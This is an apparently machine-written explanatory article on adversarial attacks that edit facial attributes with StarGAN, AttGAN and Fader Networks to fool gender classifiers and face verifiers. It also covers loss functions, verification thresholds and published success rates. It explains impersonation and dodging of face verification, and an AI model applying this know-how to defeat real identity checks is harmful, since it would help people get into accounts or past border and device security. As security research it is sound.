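# Adversarial attacks on face recognition through attribute editors: StarGAN, AttGAN and Fader Networks

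## Adversarial faces and how success is counted

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns images, and the usual alteration is a pattern spread over the whole picture, too faint for a person to notice. Face recognition is an obvious target because phone unlocking, online identity checks and border control depend on it.

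These attacks change a face visibly, using an attribute editor such as Fader Networks, AttGAN or StarGAN, which date from 2017 and 2018. An attribute editor is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and an attribute vector (a list of numbers, one for each named property) and returns the same face with, for example, blond hair or eyeglasses. The attacker leaves the editor unchanged and adjusts the values it processes until the recognition model makes an error. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) searches over the attribute vector, which gives the attacker only a handful of numbers to vary. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) searches over feature maps, the arrays of numbers that one layer inside the editor passes to the next, which gives the attacker hundreds of thousands of numbers to vary.

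### Attacks on the pixels themselves

A model receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels, the format that Qiu and colleagues use, holds 37,632 of them. Researchers usually measure a change to the list in one of two ways, both of which *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) defines. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. The L2 size is the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

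L-infinity and L2 can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. If an image consists of 37,632 numbers from 0 to 255, shifting them all by 8 gives an L-infinity size of 8 and an L2 size of about 1,552. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity size of 255 and an L2 size of about 442. Visible edits have a large L-infinity size however natural they look. Dark spectacles, for example, turn light skin almost black. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, the largest L-infinity change from a multi-attribute edit was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range, compared with about 3% for a shift of 8 in 255.

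A pixel-bounded attack changes the numbers directly, under a cap or a penalty on the size of the change. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the model's loss, which grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change each number in the image to raise the loss. FGSM changes every number by ε in one step, so the L-infinity size of the change is exactly ε.

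Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes it as starting from a random perturbation of the image and clipping the result after each step so that the total change never exceeds the cap.

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the iterated steps. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) observed that the iterated method moves greedily and can get stuck in a poor local maximum of one model's loss. MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of gradients, g ← μg + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁, and steps in the direction sign(g), which steadies the path and makes the finished image more likely to work on other models. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) include clipping in the same update and extend it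 to M-DI²-FGSM, which also transforms the image at random between steps.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually shortened to CW, has no cap. It penalizes the size of the change and minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where f is the margin by which some other class outscores the class the attacker wants, and zero once the wanted class leads. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out the benefit of this choice: after the model has given the wrong answer, only the size term is left, and the optimizer goes on shrinking the change. A search over the constant c then finds the smallest change that works. For the L-infinity version Carlini and Wagner had to alter the penalty, because the L-infinity size depends on the largest entry alone and gradient descent oscillated between entries. They penalize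 every entry that exceeds a limit τ.

FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM cap the size of the change at ε and can fail within that limit, so their success rates mean little without the value of ε and the pixel scale. CW penalizes the size of the change instead and can keep enlarging it until the model errs, so when its success rate is near 100%, readers should check the size of the change or the look of the image.

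### Two kinds of target

An attribute classifier labels a single face, for example as male or female, or as young or old. Joshi and colleagues attack a small gender classifier with two outputs, so there is only one wrong answer the attacker can aim for with each face.

A face verifier decides whether two photographs show the same person. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, describes the usual steps as detect, embed, compare. The system finds and aligns the face, a network turns it into an embedding (a vector that should be similar for any two photographs of one person), and the system accepts the pair if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold. Because a verifier has no class scores for CW to use, the attacker uses the distance between embeddings as the adversarial term. Qiu and colleagues run CW this way,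 with a weight of 5 on the term that keeps the pixels near the original.

An attacker can try to cause either of two errors in a verifier. Impersonation means making the verifier accept a face as a chosen other person, so the attacker has to bring the distance to that person's photograph below the threshold. Dodging, sometimes called obfuscation, means making the verifier fail to match a face to its owner, so the attacker has to push the distance to the owner's photograph above the threshold. Changing the threshold to make one attack harder makes the other easier. Qiu and colleagues' main experiments test impersonation.

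Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute gradients of the target model, which all the methods above require. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot compute them but may be able to send the target many queries and observe its scores or decisions. Black-box attackers who send no queries optimize the adversarial face on a model of their own and rely on transfer, which means that the same face also deceives a model it was not optimized on. Joshi and colleagues consider only the white-box case, while Qiu and colleagues test both.

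Both groups take their faces from CelebA, a 2015 dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labeled yes or no for dozens of attributes, including eyeglasses, smiling, pale skin and gender. These labels make the dataset convenient for training both editors and attribute classifiers. Joshi and colleagues train their gender classifier on 70% of CelebA and attack it on 500 images from the test portion. Qiu and colleagues retrain StarGAN on CelebA and draw 1,280 people from it to attack, but their verifiers were trained on a separate dataset, MS-Celeb-1M. When the classifier and editor share training data, the attack is easier than in most real settings, and results on celebrity portraits may not carry over to passport photographs or surveillance footage.

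### Where the threshold sits

Ideally, every pair of photographs of one person would be closer together than any pair from two different people. *UniFace* (2023) states this as a training goal, with a single threshold separating the two kinds of pair. In practice their distances overlap, so the operator has to choose which mistakes to tolerate, usually by fixing a false positive rate. To do this, the operator measures the distances for many pairs of different people and sets the threshold so that only one pair in 1,000, or one in 10,000, falls below it.

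One of the verifiers in *SemanticAdv* is a 101-layer residual network (ResNet-101) trained with the softmax loss. Its threshold is 1.244 at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.597 at 1 in 10,000. Qiu and colleagues describe the distance only as a "normalized L2 distance", which leaves it unclear whether they square it. For embeddings u and v of unit length,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. If the two thresholds are plain Euclidean distances, they correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.23 and 0.82. The code that Qiu and colleagues released with the 2020 conference version points to the other reading. It scales the embeddings to unit length, adds up the squared differences and compares the sum with the threshold without taking a square root. The cosines are then about 0.38 and 0.70. The table gives both conversions, next to the thresholds and accuracies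 that Qiu and colleagues report.

| False positive rate | Threshold | Cosine if the distance is squared | Cosine if it is not | Verification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.244 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 98.78% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 1.048 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 97.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.597 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 92.80% |

If an impersonator's embedding starts at right angles to the victim's, the squared distance between them is 2. The attacker must reduce that distance by 0.756 to pass the looser threshold and by 1.403, nearly twice as much, to pass the stricter one. The same edited face, at a squared distance of 0.9, counts as a success at the looser threshold (1 in 1,000) and a failure at the stricter one (1 in 10,000).

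The stricter threshold also rejects more honest users. If poor light puts the account owner at a distance of 0.8, the looser threshold admits them and the stricter one does not. Lowering the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, and a rejection is always correct for pairs of different people, so the whole fall in the accuracy column from 98.78% to 92.80% must come from genuine pairs. Qiu and colleagues do not name the test set, but if half of its pairs are genuine, the share of genuine pairs that the verifier rejects rises from about 2% to about 14%. Few operators of a phone lock would accept that, so a success rate at the stricter threshold applies to a system that is harder to enter than many in use. A study of dodging at this threshold also has to subtract the people who would have gone unmatched without an attack.

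High accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of security. *Masterface Attacks* (Nazari, 2026), a self-published technical report, describes nine artificial embeddings that match 47% of the identities in a verifier with 99.65% benchmark accuracy. Changes to the processing around that model cut the share to 0.23% but barely affected its accuracy. The embeddings are vectors, so an attacker would still need face photographs that produce them.

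Qiu and colleagues use two false positive rates to set distance thresholds at different stages of an attack on a face verifier. The generation rate, G-FPR, sets the distance at which the attacker stops optimizing. Their adversarial loss is max(κ, distance), where κ is the threshold for the chosen G-FPR, so bringing the faces closer than κ does not reduce the loss. The test rate, T-FPR, sets the threshold that the finished face has to pass. With a G-FPR of 1 in 10,000 and a T-FPR of 1 in 1,000, the attacker optimizes until the distance is below 0.597, but the finished face only has to be within 1.244. The attack does not need this margin on the model used for the optimization, but an unfamiliar model will map the same face to a different embedding, and the margin allows for that difference. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without both settings.

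Raw distances can't be compared across models either, because the models' thresholds differ. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the ResNet-101 that Qiu and colleagues trained with a cosine loss has a threshold of 1.469, while the softmax version has a threshold of 1.244.

### Accuracy that falls and success that rises

Work on attribute classifiers, following Joshi and colleagues, tends to report the target model's accuracy on the edited faces, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. Work on verifiers reports attack success, the share of attempts that produce the wrong decision the attacker wanted, where a higher figure does. A target accuracy of 14% and a success rate of 86% describe roughly the same performance.

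Target accuracy gives only a rough measure of an attack's success, because it includes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. If an attack never corrects any of these mistakes, its success rate on the images the classifier first got right is one minus the ratio of the accuracy after the attack to the accuracy before it. Joshi and colleagues give the accuracy of their gender classifier before any attack as 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix. For an attack that lowers accuracy to 50%, the success rate is 49.8% using the first figure and 47.7% using the second. This discrepancy matters more for weak attacks than for strong ones, where its effect is small.

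Neither measure accounts for whether a person would agree that the model was wrong. If an editor makes a woman's face look like a man's, a gender classifier that outputs "male" lowers the measured accuracy even though it describes the picture correctly. Similarly, if an edited face has come to resemble the victim, a verifier that accepts it may not be making a mistake. Only human judgments of the edited images can settle such cases.

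Success rates also depend on the number of attempts per face. Qiu and colleagues produce 17 adversarial images of each person, one for each edited attribute, and count success in three ways. "Best" records a success if any of the 17 deceives the verifier, "average" takes the mean over the 17, and "worst" requires all 17 to succeed. At 1 in 10,000, the same attack on the softmax ResNet-101 scores 100%, 76.64% or 19.84% depending on the rule. They compare the "best" figure with that of CW, which makes one image per face. The "best" rule is a defensible model of the threat, since an attacker may well be able to try 17 edits and keep the one that works. But it favours the editor in a comparison of methods. If each of 17 independent tries had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Edits of a single face are not independent, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

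## How Fader Networks, AttGAN and StarGAN edit a face

Nobody has a large collection of photographs showing the same people with and without each attribute, so an attribute editor has to learn from labeled faces instead of from examples of finished edits. Its training needs one loss term that preserves the face and another that makes the network use the attribute vector. Fader Networks, AttGAN and StarGAN preserve the face in similar ways, but they differ in how they make the network use the vector and where the vector enters it.

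In the formulas, x is a photograph, a is the vector of its true attribute labels (1 for present, 0 for absent), and b is the attribute vector for the wanted edit.

### Fader Networks

*Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) uses an encoder E, which compresses the photograph into a code, and a decoder D, which builds a picture from the code and an attribute vector. Each of the encoder's seven layers halves the width and height, so a 256 by 256 pixel photograph becomes 512 feature maps of 2 by 2, or 2,048 numbers.

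Training this pair only to reproduce its input does not give an editor. The code already contains the information that a person wears glasses, so the decoder can ignore the vector, and changing the vector later has no effect. Lample and colleagues therefore strip the attributes out of the code. They add a latent discriminator, a small network that predicts the labels from the code alone, and train it to minimize

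L_dis = −log P(a | E(x))

while the encoder and decoder minimize

L = ‖D(E(x), a) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − a | E(x))

The squared term is smaller when the decoder copies the input more accurately. The second term lowers the encoder's loss when the discriminator gives high probability to the flipped labels, 1 − a. A discriminator that was reliably wrong could improve by reversing its answers, so training ideally ends with a code that contains no information about the labels. The decoder then needs the attribute vector to reproduce glasses correctly.

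If the weight λ is too large, the code loses other information about the face and the pictures blur, and if it is too small, changing the vector has little effect. Lample and colleagues start λ at zero and raise it to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, a schedule they call critical. They discard the discriminator after training.

The decoder receives only true labels during training, so no term in this loss is computed on an edited face. Lample and colleagues use swapped labels only to choose among trained models. The quality of an edit depends on how completely the encoder has removed the attribute.

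Fader Networks can add eyeglasses to a face by changing one input to the decoder. Lample and colleagues write each attribute as a pair of numbers, [1, 0] for absent and [0, 1] for present. The encoder turns a photograph of someone without glasses into a code of 2,048 numbers, and with the pair [1, 0] the decoder returns roughly the original picture. To add glasses, the user keeps the code and changes the pair to [0, 1]. The pair enters every decoder layer as two extra channels, each filled with a single number, so in a network with one attribute the first layer receives 514 channels instead of 512. These uniform channels carry no information about where the eyes are, so the decoder has to infer the position of the glasses and a plausible style of frame from the code. Lample and colleagues find that the glasses differ in shape and colour from face to face.

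Crowd workers also judged the results at 64 by 64 pixels, a size that hides some of the blur. They judged 45.3% of the faces with glasses added or removed to be real photographs, compared with 78.8% of faces that the network had only reconstructed and 88.6% of genuine photographs. Their answers on whether the person wore glasses matched the intended edit 76.6% of the time. An attacker using this control would often produce a face that looks artificial, and sometimes one on which people can't see the edit.

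### AttGAN

He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, argue that removing all attribute information from the code is excessive. Attributes such as gender and age are closely tied to the rest of a face's appearance, so a code with no trace of them is likely to lose other detail as well, and the output becomes too smooth or distorted. An editor only has to guarantee that the finished picture shows the wanted attributes. He and colleagues therefore leave the code unconstrained and test the output. With x_b = D(E(x), b) as the edited face, the encoder and decoder minimize

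L = 100 · ‖x − D(E(x), a)‖₁ + 10 · L_cls − R(x_b)

L_cls = −Σᵢ [bᵢ log Cᵢ(x_b) + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − Cᵢ(x_b))]

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the sum of absolute pixel differences when the decoder receives the photograph's own labels. He and colleagues prefer absolute differences because squared ones give more blur. In the classification term, Cᵢ is the probability that an attribute classifier assigns to attribute i. The loss is small when the classifier finds the wanted attributes in the edited face. This classifier learns only from real photographs. R is the score from a critic network, which learns to rate real photographs above edited ones. A penalty during training keeps the length of the critic's gradient close to 1. Subtracting R rewards edits that resemble real photographs.

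None of these loss terms compares the edited face with the original. He et al. suggest that the network learns to preserve detail through reconstruction and also does so when editing, because the two tasks are so similar and it learns them together. They don't prove this, but their ablation study is consistent with it. When they removed the reconstruction loss, the attributes still came out right, but the identities changed a lot.

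In the ablation, He and colleagues also remove the critic while keeping the classification loss. The network then returns the original face with some noise, but the classifier still labels it with the new attributes. They suggest that the generator has learned to make adversarial examples against its own classifier. If they are right, training an attribute editor already includes an attack on an attribute classifier, and only the critic makes the generator change the face visibly.

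He and colleagues also test the constraint from Fader Networks in their own framework. When they train with only that constraint and the reconstruction loss, only the edits of eyeglasses, gender and open mouths work, and not well. Adding the constraint to the full AttGAN loss produces artifacts and changes the shapes of noses and mouths. The evidence is a set of example pictures, all from networks that handle many attributes at once. They found that Fader Networks produce blurry images in that setting. Lample and colleagues show convincing pictures of three attributes swapped together, so the objection to the constraint is stronger for AttGAN's 13 attributes than for a network that edits only one.

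### StarGAN

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, which appeared online five days before AttGAN, use a single generator G that takes the photograph and the attribute vector together. It shrinks the picture twice, passes it through six residual blocks (layers that add a correction to their input) and enlarges it again. For a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest feature maps hold 256 × 32 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, compared with 16,384 in AttGAN's code for the same size of photograph. The generator minimizes

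L_G = −R(G(x, b)) − log C(b | G(x, b)) + 10 · ‖x − G(G(x, b), a)‖₁

R is again a critic's realism score. The middle term is the domain-classification loss. A domain is the set of images that share an attribute value, such as blond hair. The classifier is an extra output of the critic network and learns the domains from real photographs. The generator lowers its loss by producing faces that the classifier assigns to the target domain.

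The last term is the cycle-consistency loss. The generator edits the face to b, then edits the result back to the true labels a, and the loss measures how much the final face differs from the original. If the first edit destroyed the shape of the nose, the second could not restore it and the loss would be high. But the loss does not penalize changes in the first edit that the second can undo. StarGAN also has no term like AttGAN's reconstruction loss, which penalizes differences between G(x, a) and x in one pass.

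The classification loss can also push an edit further than necessary. *CerfGAN* (2018), which proposes a competing editor, points out that cross-entropy keeps falling as an image moves away from the boundary between two classes, so StarGAN's training rewards moving it as far past the boundary as the other loss terms allow. AttGAN also uses a cross-entropy term, so the argument should apply to it too. Exaggerated edits may affect the target model more, but they may also make the face look less natural.

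He and colleagues judge AttGAN's pictures more natural than StarGAN's. Measured with an independent classifier, the two are about equally accurate at changing the chosen attribute, and AttGAN is slightly worse at leaving the others alone. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *STGAN*, asked crowd workers to pick the best of three edits by AttGAN, StarGAN and their own STGAN. AttGAN received 19.15% of the votes on average and StarGAN 19.27%, so the votes don't support a general advantage for either. For eyeglasses, however, AttGAN led StarGAN by 30.04% to 19.20%. The StarGAN model that Choi and colleagues compare with other editors on CelebA controls only hair color (black, blond or brown), gender and age. An attacker who wants to add eyeglasses therefore has to retrain it, as Qiu and colleagues did for their 17 attributes.

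### Where the attribute vector enters

Fader Networks feed the vector of attribute labels into every layer of the decoder. AttGAN also feeds it in on the decoder side, and *SeCGAN* (2021), which uses AttGAN as a baseline, describes layers that join the labels to the feature maps at several scales. In both editors the encoder processes only the photograph, so its output doesn't depend on the vector. StarGAN copies each label across a plane the size of the photograph and stacks these planes on the three colour channels. With five labels, its first layer receives eight planes, and the labels can affect every feature map that follows.

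An attacker who searches over the attribute vector of a Fader Network or AttGAN can run the encoder once for each photograph and save the result. Each search step then only has to run the decoder and the target model and compute the gradient with respect to the vector through them. With StarGAN, the attacker has to run the whole generator at every step.

An attack that mixes feature maps from the original and the edited face only works at layers after the attribute vector enters the network. The encoders of AttGAN and Fader Networks don't receive this vector, so the two sets of maps are identical at the encoder's output and mixing them changes nothing. The attacker has to mix inside the decoder, after the vector has entered. Mixing the maps in AttGAN's skip connections has no effect either, because these connections copy them straight from the encoder. In StarGAN, the two sets differ from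 the early layers on, so the attacker can mix them there.

StarGAN's earliest maps may depend only weakly on the labels, however. Away from the picture's edges, a uniform label plane adds the same amount to every position of a first-layer feature map. StarGAN then applies instance normalization, which, as *GANs Conditioning Methods* (2024) defines it, uses the mean and standard deviation of each individual image. Subtracting the mean cancels any uniform shift. *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (2019) considers the related case of a segmentation mask with one label everywhere. In StarGAN, the cancellation is incomplete if the network pads the picture with zeros, because the first layer's 7-by-7 filters overlap the padding at about 9% of the positions in a 128-by-128 map. The label then changes the values near the edges and slightly shifts the rest, and later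 layers can amplify and spread these effects. A layer in the middle of the generator is therefore likely to be more useful to an attacker than the first one.

*StarGAN v2*, the 2020 successor to StarGAN, replaces the domain label with a style code computed from random noise or a reference photograph. An attacker could still search over this code, but its entries would not correspond to named attributes such as blond hair or eyeglasses.

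### Values between and beyond the labels

All three editors train on labels of 0 and 1, yet an attacker can feed them 0.4. The vector enters as ordinary numbers, which the network multiplies by weights and adds to its other inputs. For one attribute of value a in a Fader Network, the input to a decoder layer's normalization and activation is

W∗h + (1 − a) · p + a · q

where W∗h is the contribution of the feature maps from the layer before, and p and q are fixed patterns that the trained weights produce for "absent" and "present". Moving a from 0 to 1 slides the last two terms along a straight line from p to q. Each layer passes on a continuous change, so the output face changes continuously too, and the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to a at almost every point.

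Continuity does not guarantee that the faces in between look natural, since no training image has a label of 0.4. The evidence on whether they do is mostly example pictures. Lample and colleagues show faces that age or change gender gradually. Zhenliang He and colleagues report smooth, natural changes for AttGAN with values from 0 to 1. Choi and colleagues describe StarGAN's label only as a binary or one-hot vector (one entry is 1 and the rest are 0). However, Wolfram's *StarGAN Trained on CelebA Data*, a packaged version of the network, accepts continuous inputs.

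The network extrapolates when a is outside the range from 0 to 1. At a = 3, the weights on p and q in the formula are −2 and 3, which never occur together in training. In a decoder built from convolutions, fixed normalization and ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero), the internal values eventually grow in proportion to a. AttGAN's final layer limits its output to between −1 and 1, so extreme values would push many pixels towards −1 or 1. Moderate extrapolation can still give a plausible, stronger version of the attribute, but no term in the training loss measures whether it does.

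Attackers limit the attribute values they search, but the limits differ between papers. Joshi and colleagues use −3 to 3 for Fader Networks and −1 to 1 for AttGAN, to keep the images valid. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) runs a similar search with AttGAN but allows only 0 to 1. Two attacks that vary the same five attributes can therefore search spaces of very different sizes, and the one with the wider range may succeed more often simply because it includes faces that the editor was not trained to generate.

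A value of 0 can also change the face, because AttGAN and StarGAN take a full description of the wanted face. A 0 for "young" means old, whatever the photograph shows. Choi and colleagues trained one StarGAN on CelebA and on a second dataset of facial expressions, with a mask that marks which dataset's labels apply. When they deliberately set the wrong mask, the network did not produce the requested expression. It used the zeros in the CelebA labels as valid values and made the faces older. An attacker who wants to change only the hair therefore has to set every other entry to the photograph's true label.

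### Reconstruction error

Even with every entry set to its true label, the output differs from the input. Liu and colleagues measured this reconstruction error on CelebA with two scores. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

in decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared error. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. The last column of the table converts PSNR into a typical error per number on the scale from 0 to 255. The conversion is approximate, because PSNR averaged over many images does not correspond exactly to one average error.

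| Editor | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Typical error, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Networks, one model per attribute | 30.62 | 0.908 | 7.5 |
| AttGAN | 24.07 | 0.841 | 16 |
| StarGAN | 22.80 | 0.819 | 18 |
| STGAN | 31.67 | 0.948 | 6.7 |

With no edit requested, StarGAN's typical reconstruction error is more than twice what a pixel-bounded attack with a cap of 8 allows. The error is not aimed at any target model, so it should do far less damage than an optimized change of the same size. But an attribute-edited face can still deceive a model partly through blur and shifted colours unrelated to the named attribute. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to run each face through the editor with its true labels and count the target model's errors on the results. Qiu and colleagues build a correction for reconstruction error into SemanticAdv.

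The ranking in the table should be read with care, since Liu and colleagues used the released AttGAN but retrained the other editors. They attribute the good score of Fader Networks mainly to its use of a separate model for each attribute. Lample and colleagues report root-mean-square errors of 0.0009 for Fader Networks and 0.028 for an older editor, IcGAN. On pixel values from −1 to 1, these would mean about 67 and 37 dB, far above the 30.62 and 15.28 dB that Liu and colleagues measured. If they are instead mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, they give 30.5 and 15.5 dB, so close to those measurements that a mislabeled unit seems likely.

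StarGAN reconstructs worst of the editors in the table even though it carries 262,144 numbers through its narrowest point, so the amount of information that reaches the decoder does not explain the ranking. Its training objective is a more plausible cause, since StarGAN is never trained to produce a faithful copy in a single pass. Liu and colleagues partly blame the full attribute vector. They found that AttGAN and StarGAN made blond hair blonder and altered the length of women's hair even when no attribute was changed, which fits the exaggeration that *CerfGAN* predicts. STGAN instead takes the difference b − a, so a vector of zeros means no change, and it is trained to return the original image when given that vector. When Liu and colleagues gave AttGAN and StarGAN the difference vector as well, the edits became more accurate, but the image quality remained poor.

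Skip connections reduce reconstruction error but can also reduce editing accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested AttGAN with zero, one, two and a full set of skip connections, and PSNR rose from 22.68 to 24.07, 26.13 and 29.66 dB. One connection reduced editing accuracy only slightly, but several reduced it notably, because they carry detail from the original photograph past the layers where the attribute vector acts. An attacker who chooses an editor because it reproduces faces faithfully may therefore get controls that change the face less.

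Errors also accumulate when an attacker passes a face through several editors in sequence. Joshi and colleagues chain single-attribute Fader Networks because networks with many attributes are hard to train. They find the results less sharp than those of a single network. They also find AttGAN's reconstruction more stable, which lets them vary more attributes at once.

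## Optimizing the attribute vector against a gender or age classifier

Joshi and colleagues presented their attack at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2019. They feed a trained editor's output image into the classifier under attack, so the gradient of the loss can pass back through both networks to the attribute vector.

### One step of the search

The gender classifier has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, each followed by pooling, and then two fully connected layers. Joshi and colleagues crop each photograph and resize it to 256 by 256 pixels, so the classifier takes 196,608 input values.

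They adapt the adversarial term from CW. For a photograph x with correct label y, the attacker minimizes

L = max(0, f_y(x̃) − f_o(x̃)), where x̃ = G(x, a)

Here f_y is the classifier's score for the correct label, f_o is its score for the other label, and G is the editor. If a photograph of a man scores 4 for "male" and 1 for "female", the loss is 3, and it falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. Joshi and colleagues print the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss 0 for every correctly classified face and leave the attacker no gradient to follow. This is probably an error only in the written formula, because the experiments evidently worked and the formula matches CW's term for a chosen wrong label, with the correct label put in its place.

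Unlike CW, the attack doesn't penalize the size of the change, so only the bounds on the attribute values limit the edit. The search stops as soon as the label changes, so the final face may be only just past the boundary between the two labels.

To find out which way to move attribute j, the attacker needs the derivative of the loss with respect to its value:

∂L/∂aⱼ = Σₚ (∂L/∂x̃ₚ) · (∂x̃ₚ/∂aⱼ)

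The sum runs over all 196,608 numbers in the edited picture. The factor ∂L/∂x̃ₚ measures how the loss responds to one of those numbers, and ∂x̃ₚ/∂aⱼ measures how that number responds to the attribute. Backpropagation through the classifier and then the editor computes the sum in one pass. For eyeglasses, the editor's response is large around the eyes and close to zero at the chin, so the classifier's sensitivity to the chin adds little to the sum. A pixel-bounded attack can exploit each pixel sensitivity separately, whereas an attacker with one attribute can use only a weighted sum of them.

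Fader Networks expect a pair of numbers for each attribute, so Joshi and colleagues insert a fixed layer that turns a single value a into (1 − a, a). The attacker can then vary one number while each pair still adds up to 1. The layer also keeps a between −3 and 3, a range six times as wide as the interval between the training labels of 0 and 1. For AttGAN, the layer fixes the entries that the attacker does not control at the photograph's own values and keeps the others between −1 and 1.

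Joshi and colleagues optimize the attribute vector using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so an early step changes each entry by about 0.01 whether the gradient is large or small. Moving the eyeglasses entry from 0 to 1 therefore takes around 100 steps, and moving it to 3 takes around 300. They also tried stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp, and found that Adam succeeded most often and gave sharper pictures. After each step, they run the new face through the classifier. The attack has succeeded if the classifier labels the new face differently from the original photograph. Otherwise the search continues, up to a maximum number of steps.

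### Single attributes, several attributes and cascades

In the single-attribute version, the attacker has one Fader Network and one number to vary. Joshi and colleagues use the networks that Lample and colleagues released. For the multi-attribute version, Joshi and colleagues trained three Fader Networks themselves, each controlling three attributes at once. They found the training difficult because the networks had to be deeper and wider, and without careful tuning they collapsed into producing much the same output for different inputs.

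The cascaded version avoids that training by feeding the output of one single-attribute network into the next, for example adding eyeglasses, then changing the age, then the shape of the nose. The attacker optimizes all the attribute values together, so the gradient for the first network in the chain has to pass back through all the later ones.

The AttGAN version uses a released model with 13 attributes, of which the attacker controls five or six.

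Joshi and colleagues tested each version on 500 CelebA photographs. As a baseline, they drew ten random attribute vectors for each face and kept the one with the highest classification loss. Because there are only two labels, the classifier is counted as correct on a face only if it labels all ten edited images correctly. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. "Age/gender" stands for age in attacks on the gender classifier and for gender in attacks on the age classifier.

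| Editor | Attributes | Gender classifier, optimized | Gender classifier, random | Age classifier, optimized | Age classifier, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one attribute | eyeglasses | 52 | 89 | 70 | 87 |
| | age/gender | 35 | 96 | 61 | 93 |
| | nose shape | 14 | 90 | 48 | 88 |
| Fader Network, three attributes | eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3 | 89 | 12 | 86 |
| | age/gender, chubbiness, pale skin | 1 | 81 | 7 | 85 |
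| | eyeglasses, age/gender, smiling | 3 | 87 | 28 | 84 |
| Cascade of Fader Networks | eyeglasses, age/gender, nose shape | 18 | 55.6 | 30 | 68 |
| | age/gender, nose shape, eye shape | 20 | 93 | 42 | 68 |
| | eyeglasses, nose shape, eye shape | – | – | 31 | 80 |
| AttGAN | eyeglasses, age, pale skin, mustache, hair colour | 70.4 | 32.8 | – | – |
| | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4 | 40.4 | – | – |

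Ten random changes of age left the gender classifier at 96% accuracy. That is slightly above 95.6%, the lower of the two published figures for unedited faces; the other is 99.7%. With 500 photographs, chance alone can shift such a percentage by almost 2 points, so the comparison doesn't settle which figure is right.

For Fader Networks, optimizing the attribute values by gradient search works much better than choosing them at random. With random values, the gender classifier is still right on more than 80% of faces in every case except one cascade, whereas with optimized values in a three-attribute network it is right on 3% or fewer. The age classifier is harder to fool with every Fader version, but optimized values again work better than random ones.

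Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks grow stronger as the attacker gains attributes. The Fader results fit this, but the rows differ in more than the number of attributes. Joshi and colleagues trained the three-attribute networks themselves but took the single-attribute ones from Lample and colleagues. They also report no result for chubbiness or pale skin alone, and four of the six three-attribute results include both. The cascades and the three-attribute networks also use different sets of attributes, so the gap between 18–20% and 1–3% could come from the choice of attributes as easily as from the chaining.

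The appendix also shows the attack on traffic scenes from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset and on a classifier with more than two classes.

### Where random guessing beats the gradient

With five AttGAN attributes, the gender classifier was still right on 352 of 500 faces (70.4%) after the optimized attack, but on only 164 after ten random guesses at the attribute values. If both tests used the same faces and limits, random guessing fooled the classifier on at least 188 faces where the gradient search failed. The optimized attack's low success rate is therefore due more to the search than to the limits of AttGAN's controls.

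Joshi and colleagues' text suggests that the two numbers in this row were not swapped by mistake, although swapping them would make the row look like the others. They write that adding eyebrows lowered accuracy by nearly 30%, which fits a fall from 70.4% to 39.4%, and they acknowledge one case in which random sampling did better.

They attribute that fall to the addition of a sixth attribute, the eyebrows. This is doubtful, because random sampling had already brought accuracy down to 32.8% with five attributes. Faces that fooled the classifier could therefore be made without editing the eyebrows, and the gradient search found more of them with six attributes than with five. Even with six, it only matched random sampling: accuracy was 39.4% with the gradient search and 40.4% with random sampling, a difference of five faces. Oddly, random sampling did worse with six attributes than with five,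 by 38 faces, which is more than chance would usually produce.

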